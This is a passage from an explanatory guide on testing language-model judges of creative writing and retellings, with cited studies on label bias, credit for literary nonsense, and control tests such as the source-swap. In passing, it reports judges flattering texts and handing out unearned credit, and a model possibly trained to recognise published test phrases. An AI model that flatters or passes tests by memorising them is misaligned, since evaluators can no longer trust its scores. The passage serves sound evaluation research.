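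The labels even affected verdicts on a rule that anyone can check. One of the styles is the lipogram, here a text without the letter "e". The published translation obeys the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials with correct labels and in 23 of 36 with swapped labels. GPT-4o Mini justified its choice by praising the text for leaving out the letter. People chose GPT-4's version less often when the labels were swapped, with the count falling from 12 of 31 to 6 of 33. These numbers are small, but they are a good reason to have a program check any countable rule.

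The models' stated reasons also changed with the labels. They described the translator's heavy phonetic spelling in the Cockney version as commitment to the accent when the text was labeled "human" and as "caricatured" when it was labeled "AI". In a larger experiment with 14 models, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, the same model discussed the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with swapped labels. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of pairs. When both explanations discussed whether the texts obeyed a formal rule, that argument favored a different text 30.1% of the time. For arguments about clarity, this happened only 9.0% of the time.

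Evaluators should remove authors' names and model names before grading. The grading model may still recognise a famous text from its training data.

### When readers disagree

Low agreement between a model judge and human raters is weaker evidence against the judge if the raters disagree among themselves. In the study of five-sentence stories, Ismayilzada and colleagues compared ratings from two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience, whom they call experts, with those from 96 untrained readers. On a five-point scale for creativity, the experts gave human-written stories 3.58 and model-written ones 2.33. The untrained readers gave 2.45 to the human-written stories and 3.65 to the model-written ones, and the model judges gave 2.41 and 4.26. The judges therefore agreed with the untrained readers, and not the experts, that the model-written stories were more creative.

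The experts may also have been biased against stories that sounded like a model's. They didn't know who had written the stories, but they guessed correctly 94% of the time. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained readers guessed correctly 81% of the time and still preferred the models' stories.

A difference in what the groups noticed seems more important. Untrained readers and model judges gave higher ratings to stories with more different words, while experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed more from others written for the same task. Each expert read all 431 stories and could see how repetitive the models were. The models' stories used the phrase "in the heart of the" 33 times. Each untrained reader saw only about 14 stories, and a model judge that receives one story per request has no others to compare it with. Originality depends partly on how a text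 differs from others, so a judge needs other outputs for the same task to assess originality properly.

Readers can also disagree without splitting into groups. In *CLIN*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) had five people and seven language models rate 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. The reliability of the averaged human ratings ranged from 0.40 to 0.56 depending on the quality being rated, where 1 would mean no noise. As a rough rule, a judge's correlation with such ratings can be no higher than the square root of their reliability, so at 0.40 even a judge that captured everything the readers had in common would reach only about 0.63.

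But noise doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the judges also missed something that readers shared. The human ratings for originality and attractiveness were equally reliable, at 0.40, yet the judges' average correlation with these ratings was about 0.40 for originality and only 0.07 for attractiveness. For emotion, it was 0.20 on texts by people and 0.09 on texts by a model, even though readers agreed slightly more about emotion than about originality.

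Combining judges didn't recover agreement with readers on attractiveness. A majority vote among three of the strongest models had a correlation of 0.06 with readers, and a debate among the same models reached 0.12. More human ratings would reduce the noise in the standard, but they wouldn't make the judges better at predicting what readers find attractive. For the lighthouse retellings, an evaluator would do best to collect several ratings per text from the intended readers, check the judge against them on each quality, and have people score any quality on which the judge fails.

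## Why judges give credit to incoherent text

The stories in those tests all made sense. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested how a model's ratings change as a text sounds more literary but makes less sense. The news agency AFP described the experiment in March 2026 in *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, published in The Star.

Heilig began with three flat sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and notices a surveillance camera. He rewrote them many times with words from chosen categories, such as references to the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of each version out of 10. The most extreme versions were almost pure nonsense. The models gave a high rating to one that opens with "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton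 pooling in existential void" and closes with "Photons whispering prayers".

The tests covered models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, to GPT-5.4. Switching on their reasoning features didn't remove the effect. Heilig also added nonsense to arguments that the models had to evaluate, which sometimes improved the evaluation and sometimes worsened it.

AFP calls the ratings high but gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. All the models came from one company, which has since released newer ones. Testing newer models with the same phrases may not show whether they have improved. Heilig published a similar experiment in August 2025 and later noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that someone at OpenAI had taught the model to recognise them. The published phrases may also have ended up in its training data. In either case, a model could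 pass the test without getting better at spotting nonsense it hasn't seen before.

Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who wasn't involved, told AFP that the effect can short-circuit a model's judgement, but that he wasn't sure people are very different. He expects blind spots in almost every form of intelligence. To test whether people share this one, researchers would have to ask them to rate the same sentences on the same scale, as has been done with another kind of nonsense.

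### Essay software and pseudo-profound sentences

Essay-scoring software gave nonsense high marks well before anyone used language models as judges. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that turns a few keywords into an essay. The sentences are grammatical and full of rare words, but the essays make no sense. Commercial scoring software gave them 5 to 6 out of 6.

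That software couldn't interpret a metaphor. It scored essays on measurable features, such as length, vocabulary and sentence variety, that tend to go with good marks from human graders. So a grader can reward nonsense without finding any meaning in it, and a high score for a text like Output C doesn't prove that the judge read it as poetry.

The comparison with people comes from research on "pseudo-profound" sentences, which sound deep but mean nothing. An example is "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." In 2015, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues had 198 people rate such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023), Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues gave the same 30 sentences, along with ten mundane and ten motivational ones, to GPT-4 and five smaller models. On average, the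 models rated the pseudo-profound sentences 3.70, while people rated them 2.56.

The researchers treat 3, the middle of the scale, as the line between profound and not profound, so people's average rating of 2.56 counts as correctly judging the sentences not profound. But on this scale 2 means "somewhat profound" and 3 means "fairly profound", which suggests that people also found some depth in sentences that had none. They were fooled less than the models were, which is partly what Shevlin would expect.

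The models also went wrong in different ways. GPT-4 overrated mundane and motivational sentences by about as much as pseudo-profound ones, so it was lenient in general. Two smaller models, Flan-T5 and Vicuna, overrated only the pseudo-profound sentences. Tk-Instruct was the only model that didn't seem to overrate the pseudo-profound sentences, but it gave low ratings to the motivational ones too.

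GPT-4's ratings of the nonsense fell to the human level when the prompt included one or three rated example sentences. Its ratings of the other sentences hardly changed, so the examples hadn't just made it stricter overall. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference, but the researchers had the models return only a single number, which left no room to write out any steps. Heilig's tests with reasoning switched on are better evidence that longer reasoning doesn't fix the problem.

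### Misread metaphors and missed jokes

Models make a related mistake with single words. When researchers ask models to mark the metaphorical words in ordinary prose, the models tend to mark too many. A judge with this habit could easily treat a random word as a metaphor and look for what it stands for.

*Probabilistische Intuition* (Bajohr, 2026) gives an example of how far such a search can go. In a 1978 panel of the comic strip *Nancy*, a boy called Sluggo holds up a bait tin and says in a thick Bronx accent that his employers pay him "in woims", meaning worms. A 2023 blog post, largely or wholly machine-written, tried to explain the phrase. It raised the possibility of an inside joke from Reddit or a blend of "warm coins", then cited Umberto Eco on ambiguity to suggest that "woims" lets readers reflect on their own experience of work and identity. Bajohr points out that current models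 decode the word without trouble, but the post still illustrates the general error. It treated "woims" as mysterious from the start and then offered a meaning in every paragraph.

Models that give incoherent text too much credit can also miss meaning that is there. *Drivelology* (2025) tests models on what it calls "nonsense with depth", remarks that look absurd but make a point. An example would be "I admire his stand against consumerism so much that I bought the T-shirt, the mug and the keyring." Models often took such remarks for shallow nonsense, or gave explanations that missed the joke. Instructing a judge to treat every strange sentence as worthless would therefore reduce undeserved credit but cause it to reject more text that makes a point.

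### What happens when the style is removed

Results in Moëll's *What is Good?* (2026) seem to contradict Heilig's. Moëll took passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and made them worse in six ways. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen QwQ, scored every version out of 10, R1 in five separate runs and QwQ in one. The table gives the average number of points lost.

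| Change to the passage | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Common synonyms for less common words | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Sentences made uniformly short | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Author's voice made generic | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Sentence structure simplified | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

When Moëll made all the changes at once, the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom", became "The house was bad. It had bad feelings." Passages that DeepSeek had scored 9 or 10 dropped to between 2 and 5. A judge that gave high marks to anything vaguely literary, or anything it recognised as famous, wouldn't have lowered its scores that much.

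The ranking of the single changes is less certain. Making the voice generic lowered the score of Woolf's passage by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4. With only five passages, replacing one author could move voice above structure in the ranking, and for QwQ it was already above. The passages' fame may also have reduced some of the losses. In an earlier part of the study, DeepSeek named the author or the book for four of five literary texts, so it may have kept giving Morrison credit after "spiteful" was changed to "mean".

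Moëll also found that difficult prose alone doesn't get high scores from DeepSeek. News reports had the highest reading difficulty of the six kinds of text in the study, at about a twelfth-grade level, but they scored 6. The literary passages were at about a seventh-grade level and mostly scored 9 or 10. DeepSeek's scoring was therefore more refined than that of the software BABEL fooled.

But every version that DeepSeek scored still made sense. "The house was bad" is as easy to follow as the original, and probably easier. Moëll took away the style and kept the sense, while Heilig added style until the sense was gone. Put together, the two experiments look like this:

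| | Makes sense | Makes no sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Literary style** | famous passages: 9 to 10 | Heilig's extreme versions: high |
| **Plain style** | stripped passages: 2 to 5 | neither experiment |

The scores come from different models and prompts, so only their pattern is worth comparing. A judge that scored style and ignored meaning would produce all three filled cells. Moëll's stripped passages resemble Heilig's starting text, since both consist of a few short, flat sentences. Both findings can be true because a model can be sensitive to good style and still fail to detect that a stylish sentence is meaningless.

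The two studies are in tension on one point. Heilig's method was to change words, and in Moëll's experiment changing words barely lowered the scores. But the changes were very different in size. Moëll's replacement of "spiteful" with "mean" keeps the image of a bad-tempered house and the structure of the sentence. Heilig's "photons whispering prayers" brings in a new image, in a sentence that has lost its main verb. Moëll's passages also started so close to 10 that the experiment couldn't have shown how much extra ornament would raise their scores.

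A more direct test would keep the structure of Woolf's sentences and replace the nouns and verbs with unrelated ones. If the score stayed near 9, the judge would be rewarding style alone. In a similar small-scale test, Herrera-Berg and colleagues swapped words between pseudo-profound sentences while keeping the syntax, and the ratings didn't change. But the original sentences had no meaning to lose, so a perfect judge's ratings wouldn't have changed either.

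### Four possible causes

Researchers have found the effect more often than they have explained it. Four explanations are plausible, and they lead to different remedies.

| Possible cause | How it would produce false credit | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Surface markers | Imagery, rare words and unusual syntax raise the score directly | Partly tested |
| A prompt that presupposes meaning | The judge takes it that there is some quality to find | Indirect tests only |
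| A rationale that must find something to praise | Writing the reasons produces a reading, and the score follows it | Not tested on nonsense |
| A source in view | The source supplies the sense that the output lacks | Not tested on nonsense retellings |

Surface markers are the best-supported explanation. They explain the BABEL scores completely, and Heilig's experiment changed such markers deliberately. But it probably changed several at once, so it can't show which ones a model rewards. Signs of deliberate choice are one candidate, since Moëll found that DeepSeek's written reasoning gave more weight to them than to correctness. That is a reasonable way to read Woolf, but almost every word in "eschaton pooling in existential void" also looks like a deliberate choice.

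A request to rate "literary quality" suggests that the text has some. This wording can't be the whole explanation, because Pennycook's participants answered the same question about profundity as the models and were less generous. But the prompt does matter, since including rated examples made GPT-4 less generous. The examples may have indicated that a low rating was acceptable or shown what empty sentences look like, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

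Telling a judge who wrote a text can have a similar effect. In *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) found that models rated identical stories higher when a label attributed them to a person, which fits the large effect of labels that Haverals and Martin measured. Such a label may also make a judge more likely to treat an odd phrase as intentional, but this is a guess, because the stories and passages in these studies weren't nonsense.

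The third explanation applies to judges that write their reasons before giving a score. "This line means nothing" is a short rationale, and a model that has learned to be helpful and thorough may keep writing until it finds something else to say. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) attributes excessive scores on subjective qualities to models' tendency to flatter. Its grading system uses one model to collect the evidence and another to assign the score. This might not help with Output C, because the first model could cite "unpaid clocks" as evidence of clock repair and the second would have no basis for rejecting it.

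The models in the 2023 experiment returned only a number and still overrated the nonsense, so written reasons aren't necessary for the error. A judge's reasons can also be a poor guide to what affected its score. DeepSeek often praised precise vocabulary in its reasoning, yet plainer synonyms lowered the passages' scores by less than half a point. An evaluator could test whether written reasons contribute to the error by asking for the score before the reasons in half of the cases and after them in the other half.

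Neither Heilig's sentences nor the pseudo-profound ones came with a source, so nonsense can get high marks for quality without one. Points for coverage do require a source, because a judge needs it to credit Output C with Ines Vale's clock repairs. The closest evidence on coverage is the experiment with medical answers described earlier, in which small judges often gave credit for content that another model had deleted.

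### How the source fills in Output C

Output C shows how the last of these explanations would work. It reads: "Salt gears dream the wick. Dawn is a hand of unpaid clocks. The road swallows its keeper's volt." A judge with the lighthouse passage in its prompt could go through it like this:

| Phrase | What the source offers | A generous reading | What the judge has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Salt gears" | a harbour, an automated lighthouse | machinery in the sea air has replaced the keeper | the lighthouse, the automation |
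| "dream the wick" | the lamp | the machine misses the flame that a person tended | the person |
| "Dawn is a hand" | the lamp turned by hand until dawn | Vale's night in the tower | Vale, the lamp, the turning |
| "of unpaid clocks" | clock repairs | her work in the village | the repairs, the village |
| "The road swallows" | the road named after her | the road takes in her name | the naming |
| "its keeper's volt" | the last keeper, the power cut | the keeper provides the missing power | the storm, the failure |

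The last column shows most of the reason a generous judge could give Output C more points than the accurate Output B. Each phrase in Output C contains one or two words that the judge can connect to the source, and the judge then supplies the facts from the source.

Without the source, "hand" could mean a clock hand, a hand of cards or a hired worker. With the source, the judge reads it as Vale's hand because K3, the fact that she turned the lamp by hand, is on the list of things to look for. The judge searches for a phrase that could express this fact, but an ordinary reader who started from the phrase would never reach the fact.

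To give credit, a judge has to stretch or ignore some words. "Unpaid" suggests that Vale repaired clocks for nothing, but the source doesn't say whether anyone paid her. "Swallows" is a strange verb for an honour. A judge looking for K4, the naming of the road, can take it to mean that the road absorbed her name. If the source had ended with the village forgetting her, the same judge could decide that the road had swallowed her memory. The phrase conveys neither ending because it fits both equally well.

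### When a metaphorical reading is spurious

A judge has to accept some metaphors. In the earlier retelling where the dead lamp "borrowed Ines Vale's arms", readers can understand that she turned the lamp herself, so the retelling deserves the point for K3. The evaluator needs a rule that accepts this reading and rejects the ones in the table above.

The author's intention settles the question of "woims", since the cartoonist plainly meant "worms". It is much less helpful with the poems of Ern Malley, which the Australian magazine *Angry Penguins* published in 1944 as the work of an unknown poet who had died young. The poets James McAuley and Harold Stewart had made him up. They said they had put the poems together in an afternoon, partly from books that were lying around, including a report on draining the breeding grounds of mosquitoes. They wanted to show that admirers of modernist verse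 couldn't tell it from nonsense.

If the merit of the Malley poems depends on what their writers intended, then Max Harris, the editor who had praised them, was wrong. But several later poets and critics have admired the poems while knowing about the hoax. They usually argue that McAuley and Stewart were talented and wrote better than they meant to. The two also had an obvious motive to exaggerate how careless they had been. Authors can be mistaken or misleading about their own work, so even a signed statement of intent doesn't settle whether the poems have merit.

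This standard is even harder to apply to generated text. People disagree about whether a language model intends anything by what it writes, and Bajohr leaves aside the related question of whether a model can interpret a text in the full sense. A judge given only the output can't tell what anyone meant by "unpaid clocks".

A second standard is whether the text itself supports an interpretation. The literary theorist Stanley Fish described a case that shows how little this standard can exclude. In 1971 he left a list of surnames on the blackboard after a class on linguistics and literary criticism. When students of seventeenth-century religious verse came in, he told them the list was a religious poem and asked them to interpret it, which they did easily. "Jacobs" suggested Jacob's ladder, a route to heaven. "Rosenbaum", German for rose tree, suggested the Virgin Mary, and "Thorne" the crown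 of thorns.

Fish's students were in much the same position as a judge grading Output C. An authority had told them the text had meaning, and they had many Christian symbols in mind, which served as a source. They could point to a word on the board for each reading. Almost any reading has support if support only requires connecting it to some word in the text.

Fish, however, argued that a text becomes a poem because readers approach it as one, with habits they share, so he didn't think his students had made a mistake. One can accept his view of poetry and still refuse Output C its points for fidelity, because a text that readers can make into a poem doesn't necessarily tell them that Ines Vale repaired clocks.

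Fish also thought that his students could have done the same with any list of names, and this suggests a better standard. A reading should be specific to the text and the source. It should stop working when either of them changes. Take an invented source that has nothing to do with lighthouses:

> "In 1931 the salt works at Pell stopped paying its clockmakers. They walked out at dawn and blocked the road until the gatekeeper cut the power."

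Output C fits this passage better than the one it is supposed to retell. The "salt gears" are the machinery of the salt works, the "unpaid clocks" are the clockmakers, the "hand" is a hired hand, and the "keeper's volt" is the electricity that the gatekeeper cut. Dawn and the road also match. Output B can't be read this way, because it says that someone automated a lighthouse in 1988 and that Ines Vale turned a lamp, and neither could describe a strike at a salt works. Changing the source this way is also a convenient control test for a real judge.

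The words of the text can also be rearranged. "Clocks are a dawn of unpaid hands" uses nearly the same words as Output C's second sentence, and a judge could read it as Vale's repair work and her night in the tower just as easily as the original. A similar change to the metaphorical retelling gives "Ines Vale borrowed the dead lamp's arms", which no longer tells the reader that she turned the lamp. Word order therefore carried information in the retelling but not in Output C.

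Specificity alone isn't enough. The names and date in "Vale Carrow 1988 clocks the until" match only one of the two sources, but the text states nothing. A vague summary has the opposite problem. "A woman did a hard job in the dark" is true of Vale, but also of many other people. It should earn little credit because it says almost nothing, not because the match is spurious.

The earlier rule still applies to metaphor. A fact should get its point only if a reader without the source can get it from the words, and the string of names doesn't allow that. The reading should also fail when the source or word order changes, which gives the judge a way to check whether it is being too generous. The rule will sometimes deny points to good writing, such as an allusion meant only for people who know the original story. That kind of allusion belongs in the separate score for literary quality.

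The rule is kinder to deliberate nonsense verse than one might expect. Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" is full of invented words, but its grammar is intact and it tells a story. A reader who has no idea what "vorpal" means still learns that a boy kills a monster with a sword and that his father is delighted. A retelling of the lighthouse passage could work in the same way:

> "When the storm snabbed the power, old Ines Vale went grumpling up the tower and twizzled the lamp by hand till dawn."

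Although the words "snabbed" and "grumpling" are made up, the sentence conveys K3 to someone who has never heard of Carrow Point. It wouldn't fit the strike at the salt works, and it would lose its meaning if the words changed places. Output C has only one verb that might confuse a reader, yet nobody could say from it what had happened.

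## Testing a judge with texts whose score is known

Output C, the nonsense text about salt gears and unpaid clocks, deserves no points for conveying the lighthouse story. If a judge gives it any, the judge is wrong, regardless of anyone's taste. Evaluators can build other control texts for which they know in advance the correct score, or how an edit should change the score.

| Control text | Correct result | Failure it exposes |
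|---|---|---|
| A good output with an unrelated source | no points for coverage or faithfulness | the judge ignores the source |
| The source's own words, shuffled | no points | the judge rewards shared vocabulary |
| Fluent text on another subject | no points for coverage or faithfulness | the judge rewards good prose |
| A good output with its sentences reordered | same facts, lower coherence | the judge ignores order |
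| A good output with a fact altered | lower faithfulness | the judge misses errors |
| A good output with padding | same coverage, lower conciseness | the judge rewards length |
| A good output, harmlessly reworded | same score | the judge reacts to wording |

Grading a good output against an unrelated source is much like grading fluent off-topic text against the original source, but the two controls keep different things fixed. The first keeps the output the same, so any change in its score comes from the source and its key facts. The second keeps the source and key facts the same, so it tests the exact criteria that real outputs will face. An evaluator who swaps the source must also swap the list of key facts, because otherwise the judge still has Vale's clock repairs in its prompt and can still find them in "unpaid clocks".

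### Why one control is not enough

Suppose a judge scores Output C against the lighthouse passage and gives it 5 out of 10. It gives the same output 3 against an unrelated source, and it gives 4 to the lighthouse passage with its words in random order.

The shuffled words state nothing but still get 4, so a text can earn nearly all of Output C's points just by containing the right words. An evaluator who tried only the unrelated source might instead conclude that C conveys something about Carrow Point, because it scores two points higher with its own source. Testing only the shuffled words would also be misleading, because the judge might give about 4 to any text.

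The scores suggest that about three of Output C's five points come from the judge's general generosity and one from shared vocabulary. The last point could come from an imaginative reading by the judge or from chance. This split is rough because the shuffled words differ from Output C in more than their order. Scoring the shuffled words against the unrelated source would show whether they also get about 3.

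A judge that gives everything 0 would pass all of these tests. The set therefore needs good texts too, such as Output A, which conveys three of the four key facts.

### The source-swap test

A single unrelated source may happen to be easy or hard to match. The source-swap test avoids this by using many sources:

1. Collect several outputs, each with its own source and list of key facts.
2. Have the judge score every output against every source, without telling it which pairs belong together.
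3. Average the scores of the matched pairs and, separately, those of the mismatched pairs.
4. Pair the outputs with the sources at random, using each source once, and average the scores of those pairs. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Count how often a random pairing has an average at least as high as the true one.

The random pairings need no further requests to the judge, because all the scores are already in the table. Here is an invented example with four outputs:

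| | Lighthouse source | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output C | **5** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Output for source 2 | 2 | **8** | 2 | 1 |
| Output for source 3 | 2 | 1 | **7** | 2 |
| Output for source 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | **8** |

The matched pairs average 7.0 and the mismatched pairs 2.0. There are 24 ways to pair four outputs with four sources, and only the true pairing averages as much as 7.0. If the sources didn't affect the scores, the true pairing would have the highest average about one time in 24, so this judge seems to use the sources. But Output C scores only two points higher with its own source, while the others score between five and seven points higher, so an evaluator should look at the gap for each output as well as the average.

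With more outputs, there are too many pairings to check them all. *UtilityBench* (2026) gives the usual formula for random samples, in a test of whether a model's scores follow human ones:

p = (1 + number of random pairings that do at least as well) ÷ (number of random pairings + 1)

None of the 9,999 random pairings matched the real result, so p was 1 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0001. The test shuffled scores only within groups of similar records. The same precaution is useful when swapping sources, because a judge could otherwise produce a large score gap just by telling a news report from a fairy tale. Swapping news reports only with other news reports is a harder test.

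In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026), who work for the company that runs a test of students' personal and professional skills, paired 545 answers from the test with the wrong questions. Here the question plays the role of the source. GPT-5 models assessed features of each answer, and a statistical formula turned the results into a score from 1 to 5.

| Question paired with the answer | Average score | Answers given the lowest score |
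|---|---|---|
| Its own | 3.11 | 3.7% |
| Another on the same skill | 2.38 | 13.2% |
| One on a different skill | 1.69 | 35.0% |

The system clearly used the question, but answers to a different question on the same skill still kept about two thirds of their credit above the minimum, and those to a question on a different skill kept about a third. Some of this credit may be fair, since sensible advice about teamwork can apply to more than one situation. Swapping closely related sources calls for the same caution, because an output may correctly convey a fact that both contain.

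A wrong source can also make a judge too harsh. When Kumar and colleagues asked their judge to find errors, including a plausible but wrong document in the prompt increased false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

### Estimating the false-credit rate

Controls can also show how often a judge gives points for things that aren't there:

false-credit rate = unmet criteria marked as met ÷ all unmet criteria

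The denominator of the false-credit rate counts only the criteria that the output fails to meet, because a judge cannot give false credit for the others. If an output meets nine of ten criteria and the judge's only error is to accept the tenth, its error rate on that output is 10%, but its false-credit rate is 100%.

To measure the rate, the evaluator needs texts whose contents are known. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten statements, and each answer contained a random selection of them. Decoys, which were sentences on the same topic with a different meaning, often replaced the missing statements. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked every item on the checklist.

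The judge gave credit for 10.4% of the missing statements and denied it for only 0.1% of those present. For example, one answer about refrigerators said that expansion cools the refrigerant but never mentioned a valve. The judge still gave credit for the statement that the liquid passes through an expansion valve. As with Output C, the checklist contained the missing fact and the answer contained a related word.

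These figures cover the 180 answers for which the judge returned usable verdicts. They probably understate the rate on ordinary writing, because the answers repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, which makes a missing sentence easier to notice.

A result of no errors also leaves room for doubt. Suppose a judge gives no false credit in 60 independent trials. If its true rate were 5%, it would still have a 0.95^60, or 4.6%, chance of doing this. At the usual 95% confidence level, the 60 trials therefore rule out rates above about 5%, but not lower ones. Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three:

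upper limit after no errors ≈ 3 ÷ number of independent trials

Bringing the limit down to 1% takes 300 trials without an error.

The word "independent" matters a lot here. An evaluator can get 60 verdicts by scoring six worthless outputs on ten criteria each. If the judge reads each output either generously or strictly throughout, there are really only six trials, and the upper limit is about 39%. (The shortcut would give 50%, but it is inaccurate for so few trials.)

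Zhu's judge made its errors in clusters. Three of the 13 questions with usable verdicts accounted for 46 of its 85 errors, and five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25. Allowing for the clustering by question, Zhu puts the false-credit rate between 5.5% and 15.5%. If the roughly 800 statements missing from the answers had been independent trials, the range would have been about 8% to 13%. Only about 140 independent trials would give the wider range. Testing a judge on many different sources is therefore better than adding criteria for the same few. Listing the errors by criterion also shows which criteria need rewriting.

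### Edits that should leave the score unchanged

In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), another RAND study, Dev, Sloan and colleagues present software that edits graded texts and checks whether a judge still gives the expected score. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the average share of cases in which a judge gave the expected score, on student essays graded from 1 to 6 and on two sets of replies to harmful requests, which mostly need a yes-or-no verdict.

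| Edit | Student essays | FORTRESS (harmful requests) | HarmBench (harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 83% | 68% |
| Spacing or indentation changed | 35–53% | 73–83% | 50–62% |
| Paraphrased | 60% | 58% | 72% |
| Made longer | 43% | 65% | 77% |
| Made shorter | 48% | 73% | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording. The essay results don't support this, because the judges did about as badly on unedited essays as on essays with new spacing. Layout seems to have mattered more on HarmBench, but paraphrasing caused the larger drop on FORTRESS. Each test used only about ten texts, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The row for unedited texts is still valuable, because without it an evaluator would blame the edits for all of the judges' errors on the essays.

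Padding had little effect in Walsh and Ivan's larger experiment. Adding a restatement of the scenario made answers 77% longer and changed the average score from 3.11 to 3.12. Repeating the whole answer lowered it to 2.82. Adding a stock sentence about acting respectfully raised it to 3.28, a small gain that any student could get by memorising the sentence.

Spelling mistakes can lead a judge to find an answer that the text doesn't support. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four judges read passages about two people and decide which of them, if either, the passage pointed to as the answer to a loaded question. The researchers then added typos, slang spellings and missing punctuation. At a realistic level of noise, GPT-5.4 changed about 2% of its verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B between 4% and 12%. Changes from "neither" to one of the people outnumbered the reverse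 by up to 120 to 1, though the imbalance was much smaller in the more robust judges. This is a reason to count false credit and missed credit separately when testing a judge on summaries with harmless edits, since an overall error rate would hide such an imbalance.

### Edits that should lower the score

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) combines harmless edits with harmful ones, such as adding a false statement or removing a part, to catch judges that never change their verdicts. The software can edit the judge's instructions and rubric as well as the text. It also runs the judge several times on the original to measure how much its verdicts normally vary. The table shows results for chat conversations scored from 1 to 10 and for maths answers marked correct or incorrect. The ranges cover two models that wrote the edits.

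| Judge | Chat: harmless edits that changed the verdict | Chat: harmful edits detected | Maths: accuracy on originals | Maths: harmful edits detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 63–65% | 96–97% | 41–55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12% | 65–69% | 98% | 49–68% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2–3% | 47–53% | 90–91% | 9–10% |

Gemma, the smallest model, was the most consistent judge of the chat conversations but the worst at noticing damaged text. On maths, it judged about 90% of the original answers correctly but caught only about a tenth of the harmful edits. Accuracy on a set of mostly correct answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge can find errors.

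The detection rates call for some caution. A few kinds of harmful edit, such as breaking a formatting rule, don't necessarily make a maths answer wrong, so even a perfect judge might not reach 100%. In an example with DeepSeek on the chat conversations, Hassell and colleagues counted any drop in score as detection, and some drops will have happened by chance. DeepSeek detected none of the formatting violations, but reordering the rubric changed 15.9% of its verdicts, compared with 4.0% when nothing changed, and one conversation's score fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

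The RAND software has a similar test, which rewrites a reply so that the correct verdict reverses. The judges gave the new correct verdict 50% of the time on FORTRESS and 63% on HarmBench. These results are poor for a mostly yes-or-no choice, though they again come from very few texts.

Direct comparison makes damage easier to spot, because the judge can see the original beside the edited version. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, took ten good answers in each of four languages and damaged them in five ways: cutting the end, reordering sentences, changing numbers, removing names and repeating sentences as padding. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, saw every pair in both orders, for a total of 800 comparisons. Excluding ties, it preferred the original 81.5% of the time in English, 83.5% in Hindi, 77% in Arabic and 66% in Swahili.

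The judge chose the padded version in 3 of the 40 relevant English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of the 40 Hindi ones (25%). Each set of 40 was based on ten answers, so the gap may be partly chance. Chance is less likely to explain the Swahili results. When the two answers were swapped, the judge gave the same verdict for only 48% of the Swahili pairs, compared with 63% to 67% in the other languages. Good results in English may not carry over, so an evaluator should run the controls in the language of the outputs.

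### How a rating forms inside the model

Altered summaries can also help researchers find where in a model the score comes from. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) had GPT-4o insert one error into each summary of a news article. They used eight kinds of error, with 200 pairs of clean and altered summaries for each. The judges were Themis and Prometheus, two small models trained to evaluate text. Both return a rating from 1 to 5.

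A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes its results to the next. Both judges have 32. Vasava and Jiang ran a judge on an altered summary but replaced its internal values at one point with those from the clean summary. If the rating moved back towards the clean one, that point had helped to carry the effect of the error:

effect = (rating after replacement − altered rating) ÷ (clean rating − altered rating)

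An effect of 1 means that the replacement fully restored the clean rating, and 0 means that it did nothing.

In both judges, the earliest layers registered the change at the altered word. Middle layers, mainly 13 to 15 in Themis, carried the information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. A recognisable rating appeared only late, around layer 26 in Themis and 25 in Prometheus. The depth was the same for all eight kinds of error and for a second set of news summaries.

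The size of the penalty depended on the error. Themis's ratings settled at 2 for swapped names and reversed meanings, 4 for wrong tenses and 3 for everything else. A wrong number or date therefore got the same rating as a spelling mistake, which is a bad sign for anyone who needs the judge to penalise "2013" in place of "2003".

Vasava and Jiang conclude that the judges follow an orderly procedure rather than a shortcut based on surface features. They left out every pair whose rating stayed the same, so their evidence supports this only for errors that the judges noticed. It can't explain how a judge misses an error or why a judge might give points to Output C.

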